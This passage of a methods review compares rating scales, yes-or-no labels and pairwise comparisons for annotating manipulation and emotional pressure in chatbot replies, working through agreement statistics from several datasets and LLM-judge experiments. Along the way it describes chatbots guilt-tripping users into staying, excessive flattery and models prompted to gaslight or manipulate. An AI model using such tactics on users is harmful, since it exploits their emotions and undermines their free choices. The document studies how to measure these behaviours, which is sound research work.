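*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a small study that shows how hard it is to compare the formats fairly. Eight people answered ten questions in each of three tasks. They rated how well a caption fitted its image, chose the better match from two captioned images, and chose the better of two captions for one image. The researchers converted the ratings into pairs before measuring agreement, which removes the effect of some people rating more strictly than others.

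| Task | Average kappa between annotators | Average gap between the two items | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, converted to pairs | 0.69 | 1.39 points | 10.2 s |
| Comparisons, different images | 0.85 | 2.57 points | 9.5 s |
| Comparisons, same image | 0.78 | 1.16 points | 9.5 s |

The gaps are differences on the original dataset's five-point scale. The pairs of different images were nearly twice as far apart as the pairs implied by the ratings, so they were easier, as Minni and colleagues point out. The comparisons for a single image are a better test, because those captions were slightly closer together than the rated ones. Comparing still scored higher than rating on these, at 0.78 against 0.69.

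The treatment of ties, by contrast, favored the ratings, yet the comparisons still did better. Annotators had to choose when comparing captions, but the researchers dropped every pair to which an annotator had given equal ratings. One participant gave seven captions a 1 and three a 5, so only 21 of that participant's 45 pairs counted. Dropping ties can raise agreement considerably. Suppose two annotators see no difference in 30% of pairs and agree completely about the rest. If they have to choose, they will agree on 85% of pairs, since they will guess the same way on half of the difficult ones. If the tied pairs are dropped, they will agree on 100% of those that remain.

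The study had only eight participants and ten questions, so these results are not strong evidence. In the task with different images, seven participants gave identical answers and one differed on two questions. Those two answers account for the entire difference between a kappa of 0.85 and a perfect 1. The time savings were negligible, although Minni and colleagues cite a study of paintings in which a comparison took 10 seconds and a rating took 27.

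### Emotions in tweets

The clearest result in favor of ratings comes from Wood, McCrae and colleagues (2018), in *A comparison of emotion annotation schemes and a new annotated data set*. They had crowd workers label 2,019 tweets on four dimensions of emotion, both on a five-point scale and through pairwise comparisons that allowed "about the same". Each tweet got five ratings per dimension. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha. The last column shows alpha after the researchers converted each worker's ratings into the comparisons they implied.

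| Dimension | Comparisons | Ratings | Ratings converted to comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence (happy or sad) | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Arousal (excited or bored) | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Dominance (confident or unsure) | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Surprise | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Overall | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

On the raw figures, ratings do better for valence and arousal, and comparisons do better for dominance and surprise. Converting the ratings to orderings cuts the comparisons' lead for surprise from 0.17 to 0.02. So most of that lead came from the way people used the scale, and a researcher could get most of the same benefit from ratings by analyzing them as orderings. Wolfert and colleagues report that Phelps and colleagues found something similar for medical images, where comparisons and ranked Likert ratings both gave more accurate assessments than unranked Likert ratings.

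The result depends partly on how disagreements are counted. When one worker chose a tweet and another answered "about the same", Wood and colleagues counted only a fifth of a full disagreement, reasoning that the two workers probably saw nearly the same thing. If any difference counts as a full disagreement, the overall figures are 0.39 for comparisons, 0.41 for ratings and 0.39 for converted ratings. It is safest to conclude that the formats were about equally reliable overall, which still counts against the common belief that people are better at relative judgments. The journal version, *A Comparison of Emotion Annotation Approaches for Text*, suggests that judging two texts at once may be harder. To say which of two writers is more excited, an annotator has to work out how both of them feel.

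Wood and colleagues also tried best-worst scaling in a pilot study. Their annotators found it much harder than comparing pairs, which they preferred. Annotators agreed strongly on which item was the most intense and which was the least, but their agreement was very poor when the researchers analyzed the answers as the pairwise comparisons they imply. A best-worst answer implies that the two middle items fall between the extremes, which the annotator may not have meant.

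### Which constructs gain most from comparing

Both studies of emotion in tweets suggest that comparisons help more with difficult dimensions, such as dominance, than with easy ones, such as valence. But comparisons hardly helped with taglines, which are also difficult to judge. The two tasks may be difficult for different reasons. Few people have practice rating how dominant a tweet's writer feels, so they don't know what a 4 should mean. A comparison doesn't require them to know this, and they may still agree on which of two writers sounds more confident. With taglines, people disagree about what makes one good, and comparing two taglines doesn't resolve that disagreement.

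Emotional pressure probably has both problems, and a researcher can run a small pilot to find out which is larger. If converting the ratings into orderings raises agreement a lot, the annotators mostly differ in how they use the scale.

### Rating and ranking the same chatbot responses

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) ran the experiment closest to the labeling of AI conversations, in *Peering Through Preferences*. They collected ratings from 1 to 7 for the quality of a small language model's responses, and separately asked which of two responses was better, with "equal" as an option. The ratings implied the same result as the direct comparison for only 40.6% of 500 pairs.

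Most of the conflicts between the two formats were mild. For 45% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats produced opposite winners for 14.2% of pairs, or about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner.

People also disagree when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues checked a fourth annotator's comparisons against the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement, with half credit when only one side said "equal". Under the same scoring, the ratings and the comparisons agree 63.1% of the time, so switching formats produced no more disagreement than switching annotators. Both figures are low, since random answers given at the same rates would score about 56%, so noise could explain most of the conflict between formats.

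A second experiment suggests that noise is only part of the explanation. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, with a language model supplying the labels, and used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses to a prompt. People then judged the chosen responses against those of a stronger model. When people compared responses directly, selection by the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and selection by the ratings-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people rated each response separately, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively, a difference too small to mean much. The comparison-trained model's large advantage therefore disappeared when people rated responses separately, which suggests that the responses it chose had some quality that impresses people mainly when they see two responses together.

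The annotators' explanations hint at what that might be. For one prompt, the people who compared the responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull. The people who rated them separately gave the denser response a low score because it was too dense and didn't follow the instructions.

### Seeing two items together

Psychologists had known about such reversals for decades. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), Christopher Hsee asked students what they would pay for a secondhand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the intact one and $20 for the torn one. Students who saw both offered an average of $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one.

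Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so they ignore the number and judge the dictionary by its cover. When they see both dictionaries, they can compare the numbers of entries, and they give these more weight than the cover.

The students named a price in both conditions, so they were making absolute judgments throughout. The presence of the second dictionary reversed the order. Most experiments that compare pairwise judgments with ratings both show the annotator a second item and ask for a choice instead of a number. A researcher can separate these two effects by adding a condition in which annotators see both replies and rate each one.

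The attributes that are important for judging manipulation may be the ones that are hard to evaluate in a single reply. Suppose a chatbot recommends an investment fund and leaves out its high fee. An annotator who reads only that reply may find it helpful. The omission is obvious when the annotator also sees a reply that mentions the fee. Comparing replies should therefore expose manipulation by omission better than judging each one alone, provided that the other reply contains the missing information.

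Comparison could also draw attention to differences that don't matter. "Good night" might look cold next to a long, affectionate farewell, although no user would have found it cold on its own. Users normally see one reply at a time, so rating replies separately is more realistic when the labels are meant to predict how a reply feels to the user. Seeing two replies together may work better when the goal is to identify what the chatbot did to the user, including things the user wouldn't notice.

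### Standards that drift

An annotator's cut-off can shift during the work. In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's study, 180 of the terms came up twice for the same worker, a few minutes to a few days apart. The two ratings differed 37% of the time, and the inconsistency grew with the interval.

Random shifts would mostly average out, but some shifts are systematic. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people a long series of dots that ranged from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. When the researchers reduced the share of blue dots from half to about 6%, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Neither warning people about the change nor paying them to be consistent stopped this. The same happened when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical.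 As clearly unethical proposals became rare, people started to reject ambiguous ones that they would previously have approved.

Levari later argued, in *Range-frequency effects can explain and eliminate prevalence-induced concept change* (2022), that an older theory accounts for the drift. According to the range-frequency theory that the psychologist Allen Parducci developed in the 1960s, people judge an item partly by its position between the mildest and most extreme items they have seen, and partly by how many of those items are milder. With equal weights,

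judged intensity = ½ × position in the range + ½ × share of items that are milder

Suppose an old chatbot's replies are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in emotional pressure, and annotators flag any reply whose intensity they judge to be above 0.5. They flag half of the replies. The developer then improves the chatbot, so that 94% of replies fall in the lower half of the range. In the old batch, 40% of replies are milder than a reply with an intensity of 0.4, so annotators judge its intensity to be 0.4 and don't flag it. In the new batch, 75% of replies are milder, so annotators judge the same reply's intensity to be 0.58 and flag it.

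In this example, the share of replies above the original line falls from 50% to 6%, but the share that annotators flag falls only from 50% to 35%. The developer would conclude that the changes had achieved little. The figures assume that annotators adapt completely to the new batch and give equal weight to both parts of the formula, so real drift may well be smaller. Such drift would affect Likert ratings too.

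Mixing old and new replies in random order largely solves the problem for a single before-and-after test, because annotators then judge both chatbots by the same standard. It doesn't help a company that wants to track a rate over years, since annotators would again judge each new batch in its own context.

Pairwise comparisons between old and new replies have no cut-off that could drift, but the developer would learn only that the chatbot had improved, not whether 6% or 35% of its replies were still a problem.

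### Why agreement isn't validity

Comparisons remove some disagreement that is noise and some that is informative. If half of all annotators think that "I'll be lonely without you" crosses a line and half think it's harmless, their ratings will look unreliable when measured by kappa, but a developer might want to know that half of its users would object. Nearly all annotators will say that this reply puts more pressure on the user than "Good night" does. Agreement rises because the comparison is an easier question, not because the annotators have become better at recognizing emotional pressure.

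People can also agree with each other while judging the wrong attribute. When two replies are side by side, the easiest difference to see may be length, rudeness or the number of exclamation marks.

Only outside measures can distinguish these cases, and a few of the experiments had them. Shah and colleagues knew the distances and the ages, and Han and colleagues had the reviewers' own star ratings. Carlson and Montgomery (2017) did something similar with less tangible qualities in *A Pairwise Comparison Framework for Fast, Flexible, and Reliable Human Coding of Political Texts*. They had crowd workers compare advertisements for US Senate candidates and State Department reports on human rights, then checked the resulting scores against existing codings. Those codings are also human judgments, so a match shows that crowd workers can reproduce trained coders' judgments, but not that those judgments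 are correct.

For emotional pressure, user behavior would be a better standard for judging the two formats. A researcher could collect a few hundred chatbot farewells and have one group rate them while another compares them in pairs, with the same total time for each group. The researcher would then send the farewells to users at random. The format whose scores better predict how long users stay, or how many get angry, would be the better one for this purpose.

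## Agreement in datasets of manipulation and emotional pressure

Researchers who build datasets of manipulation usually use only one format. Their published agreement figures run from about 0 to 1.00. Comparing these figures by format doesn't reliably show which format is better, because they depend at least as much on who did the labeling, which texts they read and which statistic the researchers computed.

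### Yes-or-no labels

In *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 17 college students read dialogues between two film characters and said whether each contained mental manipulation. Three students read each dialogue, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.596. All three gave the same answer for 2,915 of the 4,000 dialogues in the final set, so two students reading the same dialogue agreed about 82% of the time on average.

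Manipulation is rare in film dialogue, so the researchers searched for likely cases before labeling began. They matched the scripts against 175 phrases common in manipulative talk, such as "nobody cares about me". They also asked GPT-4 to flag dialogues, checked 1,378 of these by hand, and found that only 464 were manipulative. They then trained a classifier on the results to screen the rest. The students therefore saw few obviously harmless dialogues, which makes the set harder to label than a random sample. About 70% of the final dialogues count as manipulative, but this figure doesn't indicate how common manipulation is in films.

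Wang and colleagues released one version of the data with majority labels and another with only the unanimous dialogues. The unanimous version leaves out the 1,085 dialogues that annotators disagreed on, so testing a detector on it doesn't show how the detector handles those cases. In about three-quarters of them, the vote was two to one for manipulation.

Students who answered yes also picked up to three of 11 techniques, and they agreed less about these. In the unanimous version, 69% of the dialogues are labeled manipulative, but only 60% have a technique that at least two students picked. So in about one in eight of the dialogues that everyone called manipulative, no two students picked the same technique.

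*SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) used group conversations from the reality show *Survivor*, whose contestants plot to vote each other out. Five students labeled 220 conversations, about half of them manipulative, with a kappa of 0.429. Because the set was balanced, this means that two students agreed about 71% of the time. The students found anger and shaming fairly easy to recognize, but struggled with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. This makes sense, because anger shows in the words themselves, while recognizing feigned innocence requires knowing what the speaker did.

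The lower kappa doesn't make the final labels much worse, because each conversation had five votes instead of three. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average of k answers from r, the agreement between single answers:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With kappa as r, three votes at 0.596 give a reliability of 0.82, and five votes at 0.429 give 0.79.

Agreement was highest in the study of companion apps. De Freitas and colleagues collected 1,200 farewell replies, and two of the researchers sorted them into six categories they had developed by reading the replies. Alpha ranged from 0.91 for the app Chai to 1.00 for the wellness app Flourish. The two researchers already shared an understanding of the categories that hired annotators would have had to learn from instructions. The 1.00 is the least informative figure, because neither researcher found any manipulation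 in Flourish's replies, and alpha's formula divides zero by zero when all the labels are the same.

De Freitas and colleagues then analyzed only the replies on which both raters agreed. This probably changed little, because about 13.5% of Chai's replies were manipulative, and at that rate an alpha of 0.91 corresponds to four or five disagreements in 200 replies. But if Wang and colleagues had used two students per dialogue and applied the same rule, they would have discarded 18% of their data, all of it ambiguous. A researcher estimating how common manipulation is would then be counting only the clear cases.

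The category "emotional pressure to respond" covers only questions that press the user for an answer. It accounts for 74 of the 374 manipulative replies. In a later experiment, the researchers represented it with a bot that asks whether the user is just going to leave and complains that it didn't get an answer. Of the five goodbyes in the running example, D ("After all I've done, you just leave?") fits best. "I'll be lonely without you" doesn't fit because it isn't a question, though most people would say it puts emotional pressure on the user. A researcher using these labels to study emotional pressure in the everyday sense would have to merge several categories.

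### Rating scales

Contro and colleagues asked annotators how strongly they agreed that a chatbot was being manipulative, and then asked the same about seven specific tactics, always on a seven-point scale. To qualify, annotators had to match every tactic to its definition without a mistake. Three annotators rated each conversation in a subset of 100:

| Statement | Krippendorff's alpha | Gwet's AC1 |
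|---|---|---|
| Manipulation in general | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Peer pressure | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Fear enhancement | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Gaslighting (making users doubt their own judgment) | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Reciprocity pressure (doing a favor, then asking for one) | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| Emotional blackmail | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Guilt-tripping | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Negging (making users feel bad about themselves) | 0.17 | 0.50 |

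Emotional blackmail and guilt-tripping are the tactics closest to emotional pressure, and alpha is below 0.25 for both. The annotators agreed fairly well on whether a chatbot was manipulating someone, but not on which tactic it was using, partly because the tactics overlap. For example, when the researchers prompted a model to gaslight the user, annotators often saw negging as well.

AC1 is mostly higher than alpha because the answers were lopsided, with about 80% of the conversations coming from prompts that asked for manipulation. For a tactic such as emotional blackmail, the answers are presumably lopsided the other way, since most conversations don't contain it, but this also raises AC1 relative to alpha.

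Gaslighting is the exception, with an AC1 of 0.24 and an alpha of 0.38. With yes-or-no labels, AC1 should be at least about as high as alpha, because its estimate of chance agreement is never above 0.5 and alpha's is practically never below that. The lower AC1 suggests that the researchers computed the figures from the seven-point answers, where a 5 and a 6 count as a near miss for alpha but as a plain disagreement for AC1. The choice of statistic also changes which tactics look hard to label, since gaslighting ranks third of the seven tactics by alpha and last by AC1.

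The dataset has 719 reviews of 553 conversations, so most conversations outside the subset had only one annotator. For those conversations, the guilt-tripping label is one person's opinion, and an alpha of 0.23 means a second person could easily have disagreed.

Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) used finer scales in *CogManip*. Fourteen annotators worked in seven pairs, and each pair scored 240 dialogues from 0 to 10 on fifteen strategies, such as false urgency, dependency and emotional blackmail. The scoring rules covered the chatbot's written-out reasoning as well as its replies, so the annotators had some evidence of intent that a transcript normally lacks.

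The annotators used the scales very differently. The fifteen scores add up to a total between 0 and 150. Some annotators' totals ranged from 0 to 120, and even members of the same pair had different scoring habits. The totals from the model judge, GPT-4o, fell mostly between 20 and 40. It probably gave few very low totals because its instructions told it not to give zeros lightly and to score even a single sentence of unnecessary empathy if the chatbot had planned it.

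Yue and colleagues therefore standardized the scores. They subtracted each annotator's mean from that annotator's totals and divided the result by the annotator's standard deviation. Suppose three annotators give the same three dialogues these totals:

| Annotator | Original totals | Standardized totals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 20, 30 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 2 | 40, 70, 100 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 3 | 20, 21, 22 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |

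Standardizing does what the researchers want for annotators 1 and 2, who differ only in how they use the scale. But annotator 3 may have thought the dialogues were practically the same, and standardizing makes that annotator's two-point spread, which could be noise, as wide as annotator 2's 60-point spread.

Standardizing can also remove real differences. It sets each annotator's average to 0 whether the dialogues were mild or appalling, so the scores no longer show how manipulative the chatbots were overall. It also removed any average differences between the batches that the seven pairs scored. Standardized scores show only where each dialogue stands relative to the others that the same person scored. They therefore lose the main advantage of ratings over comparisons, which is that ratings place a text on an absolute scale.

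After standardizing, the human scores had a correlation of 0.459 with the judge's, so the judge's scores account for about 21% of the variation in the human ones. Whether that correlation is good depends on how well the two human raters in each pair agreed. If their scores correlated at 0.3, the average of the two would have a reliability of 0.46 by the Spearman-Brown formula. Even a perfect judge could then reach a correlation of only √0.46 = 0.68, so 0.459 would be respectable. If their scores correlated at 0.7, a perfect judge could reach 0.91, and 0.459 would be poor.

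### Comparisons

In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) collected graded comparisons of persuasive language, a broader construct than manipulation. Annotators saw a short text next to a language model's rewrite of it, chose the one with more persuasive language, and rated the difference as marginal, moderate or heavy. They could not choose a tie. Three people judged each of 2,697 pairs, and alpha on the resulting six-point scale was 0.61.

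That matches the alpha Contro and colleagues found for manipulation in general, but Pauli and colleagues' design made high agreement more likely. They had told the models to make each text more or less persuasive, so the two versions usually differed noticeably. Annotators answered "moderately" or "heavily" about 69% of the time. Pauli and colleagues also replaced a set of answers if the annotator made more than one mistake on check questions, or if the kappa between two annotators was 0.2 or lower. They had 15.9% of the annotations redone. Such checks raise agreement by removing people who click at random, but they can also raise it by excluding a careful annotator with an unusual idea of persuasion.

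Persuasive style is also easier to recognize than manipulation, because annotators don't have to judge intent or harm. Agreement still depended on the material. When the models tried to make comments from a debate forum more persuasive, the annotators' majority choice matched the instruction no better than chance. The researchers suspect that the jargon in these comments confused both the models and the annotators.

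Pauli and colleagues point out that an average score near 0 can mean either that the texts are similar or that the annotators strongly disagree. They chose comparisons because they considered relative judgments much easier than absolute ones. Their dataset contains only comparisons, so we can't use it to test that belief.

*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong et al., 2026) used comparative and absolute judgments for different questions. To measure how intense a chatbot's praise was, two of the researchers picked the most and least intense sentences from sets of four. Weighted kappa was 0.750 across 718 of these best-worst judgments. Two researchers also read 1,000 whole responses and judged whether the praise was excessive, given who the user was and what the user had contributed. Kappa for these yes-or-no labels was 0.742.

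Excess needed its own labels because the same praise for solving a simple sum can be normal for a five-year-old and excessive for an engineer. Intensity still predicted excess well. In random pairs of one excessive and one acceptable response, the excessive one had the higher intensity score about 85% of the time. Taking the user's expected ability and the quality of the contribution into account raised this to 92%.

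The researchers then gave the yes-or-no question to two schoolteachers, with a definition of praise but no training. Kappa was 0.581 between the teachers, and averaged 0.454 between a teacher and the researchers. The question and format hadn't changed, so the drop from 0.742 to 0.454 comes from who did the labeling. Comparing the researchers' best-worst scores (0.750) with the teachers' yes-or-no labels (0.454) would show a drop of about the same size, which someone could mistakenly blame on the format.

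People agreed far less when comparing the subtler material in *But what is your honest answer?* (Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2025). A small language model answered each user question normally and then again with an instruction to manipulate, for example by implying expertise or inventing a shortage. The researchers produced a third answer by keeping that instruction but adjusting the model's internal activations to favor honesty. Crowd workers saw all three answers in random order and picked the most and least manipulative, which gives a full ranking. Three workers judged the answers to each of 130 questions.

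People ranked the manipulative reply above the normal one 72% of the time. Any two of them gave the same answer for 59% of the questions. If each person had simply picked the manipulative reply with probability 0.72, regardless of the question, two people would have agreed by chance this often:

0.72² + 0.28² = 0.60

By this standard, agreement was no better than chance, and alpha was close to 0.

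However, the workers weren't just guessing. They didn't know which reply was which, so guessing would have put the manipulative reply ahead 50% of the time, not 72%. Their shared tendency to pick it is itself a form of agreement, and the correction for chance removes it. Suppose the researchers had recorded whether each person picked the reply in the earlier or later position on the screen, with positions assigned at random for each question and then matched across people. Chance agreement would then have been 50%, and the same answers would have given

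kappa = (0.59 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.18

The kappa of a set of comparisons depends on how the researcher names the two options, which is arbitrary. Naming them at random is better for measuring whether people agree on which reply is more manipulative. Naming them by type measures only whether people agree on the comparisons where the usual order is reversed.

The alpha for the full ranking was 0.20. It rose to 0.23 when the researchers left out four categories, such as false dichotomy, in which the normal replies were often as manipulative as the others. This looks like agreement about individual replies, but the general tendency can explain nearly all of it. In the nine remaining categories, people ranked the manipulative reply above the normal one 77% of the time. Suppose they also ranked it above the honesty-adjusted reply 77% of the time, and that nothing else about the questions mattered.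 On a scale from 1 (least manipulative) to 3 (most), its average rank would be 1 + 0.77 + 0.77 = 2.54, and the other two replies would average 1.73. The expected correlation between two people's rankings is then

(0.54² + 0.27² + 0.27²) / 2 = 0.22

where 0.54 and 0.27 are the distances from the middle rank. That is almost the same as the reported 0.23.

Such labels can show that an instruction made a model more manipulative. In the nine categories, the workers' combined judgments ranked the manipulative reply above the normal one for 92% of the questions. But three people's answers contain very little information about how one question differs from another, so the labels aren't good enough to score each reply individually.

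### Why the figures can't rank the formats

| Study | Format | Annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Categories of manipulation, or none | Two of the researchers | Alpha 0.91 to 1.00 |
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | Yes or no (excessive praise) | Two of the researchers | Kappa 0.742 |
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | Yes or no (excessive praise) | Two schoolteachers | Kappa 0.581 |
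| Wang and colleagues | Yes or no | 17 students | Kappa 0.596 |
| Khanna and colleagues | Yes or no | Five students | Kappa 0.429 |
| Contro and colleagues | Seven-point scale | Seven screened annotators | Alpha 0.61 in general, 0.17 to 0.59 for tactics |
| Pauli and colleagues | Graded comparison | Screened crowd workers | Alpha 0.61 |
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | Best-worst scaling | Two of the researchers | Weighted kappa 0.750 |
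| Eshuijs and colleagues | Ranking of three | Crowd workers | Alpha 0.20 |

Agreement ranges from 0.17 to 1.00 for absolute labels and from 0.20 to 0.75 for comparative ones, so it varies much more within each format than between them. The researchers who labeled their own data agreed at rates near the top of both ranges. The crowd workers who compared subtle replies were near the bottom, but nobody knows how well they would have agreed if they had rated each reply alone.

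The mix of easy and hard texts can change kappa substantially, even with the same annotators and format. Suppose two annotators agree on 95% of clear cases and 60% of borderline ones, and half of their answers are yes. If 80% of the texts are clear, they agree 88% of the time and kappa is 0.76. If only 20% are clear, they agree 67% of the time and kappa is 0.34.

No published experiment appears to have had people label the same texts for manipulativeness both by rating and by comparing. The closest substitute is a test by Eshuijs and colleagues in which GPT-4.1 scored replies from 0 to 10 for manipulation, either one at a time or with the normal and manipulative replies side by side. For replies from Llama-3.1-8B, a randomly chosen manipulative reply outscored a randomly chosen normal one 83% of the time when GPT-4.1 saw replies alone, and 90% of the time when it saw them in pairs. GPT-4.1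 gave scores in both conditions, so the test measures the benefit of seeing a second reply, not of choosing between replies instead of scoring them.

The benefit also depended on what the second reply was. In the main experiment, which used replies from a different model, GPT-4.1 reached 85% when judging single replies. Also showing it an honesty-adjusted version of each reply raised this to 91%, while showing it another answer to the same prompt lowered it to 78%. The smallest version of GPT-4.1 fell from 81% to 73% even with the honesty-adjusted reply. An uninformative second reply might also mislead a human annotator, but testing that would need a separate experiment.

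### Whether the labels predict effects on people

Yue and colleagues scored how well the user in each dialogue resisted manipulation, then averaged the scores for each of 13 models in each of five kinds of scenario. Across these 65 averages, resistance had a strong negative correlation with the total manipulation score (−0.89). Of the individual strategies, emotional blackmail (−0.81) and dependency (−0.73) had the strongest correlations with resistance.

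This result is weak evidence about how human beliefs change. GPT-4o played the users, with instructions to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the chatbot exploited one of the user's weaknesses. The judge was also a version of GPT-4o, and it scored both the manipulation and the user's resistance in a single answer, so it could easily have given a dialogue a low resistance score just because it found the dialogue manipulative. Averaging many dialogues also makes correlations look stronger than they are for single dialogues.

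The farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues did involve people, and the labels partly predicted how long they stayed in the chat. All five manipulative farewells kept people there longer than the neutral one, after which they stayed 16 seconds on average. Besides the hint at "one more thing" and the bot that grabs the user's arm, the researchers tested pressure to respond (55 seconds), premature exit (43) and emotional neglect (42). A yes-or-no label for manipulation would thus have separated the messages that delayed people from the one that didn't.

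The labels would have been less useful for predicting how long people stayed. Among the participants who kept chatting, negative reactions were most common after the arm grab (33%) and emotional neglect (21%), followed by pressure to respond (11%), premature exit (6%) and the hint (4%). The rank correlation between these rates and time spent was −0.3. Five messages are too few to show that offensive tactics work less well, but there is no reason here to expect a ranking by perceived pressure to match a ranking by effect. In a separate experiment, the researchers found that coercive or needy farewells had the worst results on measures such as perceived manipulation and the intention to quit the app. Emotional neglect, a needy tactic, kept people for the shortest time of the five.

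Time spent is an imperfect measure of influence too. Of the participants who wrote back after a manipulative farewell, about 75% repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it, so some of the extra time was spent saying goodbye again. The researchers' analysis suggests that curiosity drove the response to the hint, while anger drove many of the short replies to the other tactics. A single score for emotional pressure would have to combine messages that people follow up out of curiosity with messages that they stay to complain about.

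Such differences between messages may also explain why Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that the frequency of manipulative cues didn't consistently predict whether manipulation succeeded. A count weights every cue equally, but in the farewell experiment a single hint delayed people more than twice as long as a plea not to leave. Better agreement on whether a cue is present wouldn't correct the equal weighting, whatever the labeling format.

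## Experiments with language models as judges

People often order texts more accurately by comparing them than by rating them, partly because some annotators are stricter than others. That reason doesn't apply when one model rates every reply with the same prompt, because all the ratings come from the same annotator. The model also normally sees each reply in a fresh conversation, so its standards can't drift over a long session. But model judges have other problems, which affect comparisons and ratings differently.

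### Bunched ratings

*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) tested both formats on political texts that crowd workers had already compared in pairs. The comparisons covered fear of immigration in survey answers, negativity about opponents in campaign ads, and grandstanding in statements from congressional hearings. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the human comparisons and used the resulting scores as the reference. Five open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families then rated the texts from 1 to 9 and, separately, compared them in pairs.

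The raw ratings bunched on a few numbers. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, gave most of the campaign ads either a 1 or an 8. The numbers differed between models, even within the same family. One likely cause is that some numbers are more common in the training data. In one large training set, "25 percent" appears about five times as often as "24 percent" or "26 percent". Bunching is a problem because two texts with the same rating can't be ranked against each other.

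Probability weighting recovers some of the lost detail. Before a language model outputs a rating, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose that for reply C it puts 60% on "6", 30% on "7" and 10% on "8". The usual method records the most probable answer, 6. The weighted rating is

0.6 × 6 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.1 × 8 = 6.5

If, for another reply, the model puts 60% on "6", 30% on "5" and 10% on "4", the plain rating is also 6, but the weighted rating is 5.5. When some of the probability falls on tokens that aren't valid ratings, the researcher divides the weighted sum of the valid ratings by their total probability.

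Weighting by probability changes the rating little when a model puts nearly all its probability on one number. With 98% on "6" and 2% on "7", the weighted rating is 6.02. Llama-3.3-70B put so much probability on single ratings that its weighted scores still bunched together.

With many commercial models, researchers can see few or none of these probabilities. They can approximate the weighted rating by asking the same question repeatedly, with the model's normal randomness switched on, and averaging the answers. In the first example, 20 answers would estimate the 6.5 with a standard error of 0.15. Licht and colleagues also had the models answer without reasoning in writing first, because earlier work had found that such reasoning can push nearly all the probability onto one rating.

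### Rating and comparing political texts

Pairwise comparison produced better scores than plain ratings, but weighted ratings generally ranked the texts at least as well as pairwise comparison. The table shows results for two of the models, with five worked examples in the prompt. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the error is their typical distance from the human scores (the root mean squared error).

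| Construct | Judge | Rank correlation, rating | Rank correlation, comparing | Error, rating | Error, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Fear of immigration | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Negativity of ads | Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Negativity of ads | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
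| Grandstanding | Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Grandstanding | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.23 |

Comparing texts in pairs produced smaller errors than rating them individually for fear and grandstanding, even though it ranked the texts less accurately. A judge can put texts in the right order and still get the distances between them wrong, for instance by rating most of them near the top of the scale. A researcher with some human-scored texts could correct the distances without changing the order by fitting a rising curve from the ratings to the human scores.

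The reference probably favored pairwise comparison, since it also came from pairwise comparisons and a Bradley-Terry model. That makes the higher rank correlations for ratings more convincing and the smaller errors for comparisons less convincing.

The worked examples in the prompt sometimes helped a great deal. When Qwen-2.5-7B rated fear of immigration, they raised the rank correlation of its ratings from 0.63 to 0.81. Someone labeling emotional pressure would first need to write and rate such examples. Licht and colleagues also warn that their results may not carry over to other constructs, such as the anxiety in users' messages.

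### Training a small model on pairs

Comparisons were more useful as training data. Licht and colleagues trained small models on human comparisons in the way that developers train reward models. For each pair in the training data, training reduces

loss = −ln s(score of the winner − score of the loser)

where s is the logistic function. If the winner scores 0.69 higher, the loss is 0.41. If it scores 0.69 lower, the loss is 1.10, so training pushes the two scores apart in the right direction. Once trained, the model can score a new text without comparing it with anything.

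The table shows DeBERTa-v3-large's rank correlations with the human scores. This model has less than 1% as many parameters as the largest prompted model.

| Training pairs | Fear of immigration | Negativity of ads | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| All available (2,729 to 32,308) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| None (best prompted rating) | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.66 |

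The small model did best relative to prompting on grandstanding, where 500 pairs were enough to match the best prompted model. Grandstanding was also the hardest construct for the prompted models, which is encouraging for emotional pressure. At the 20 cents per comparison that Narimanzadeh and colleagues paid crowd workers, 2,000 pairs would cost $400.

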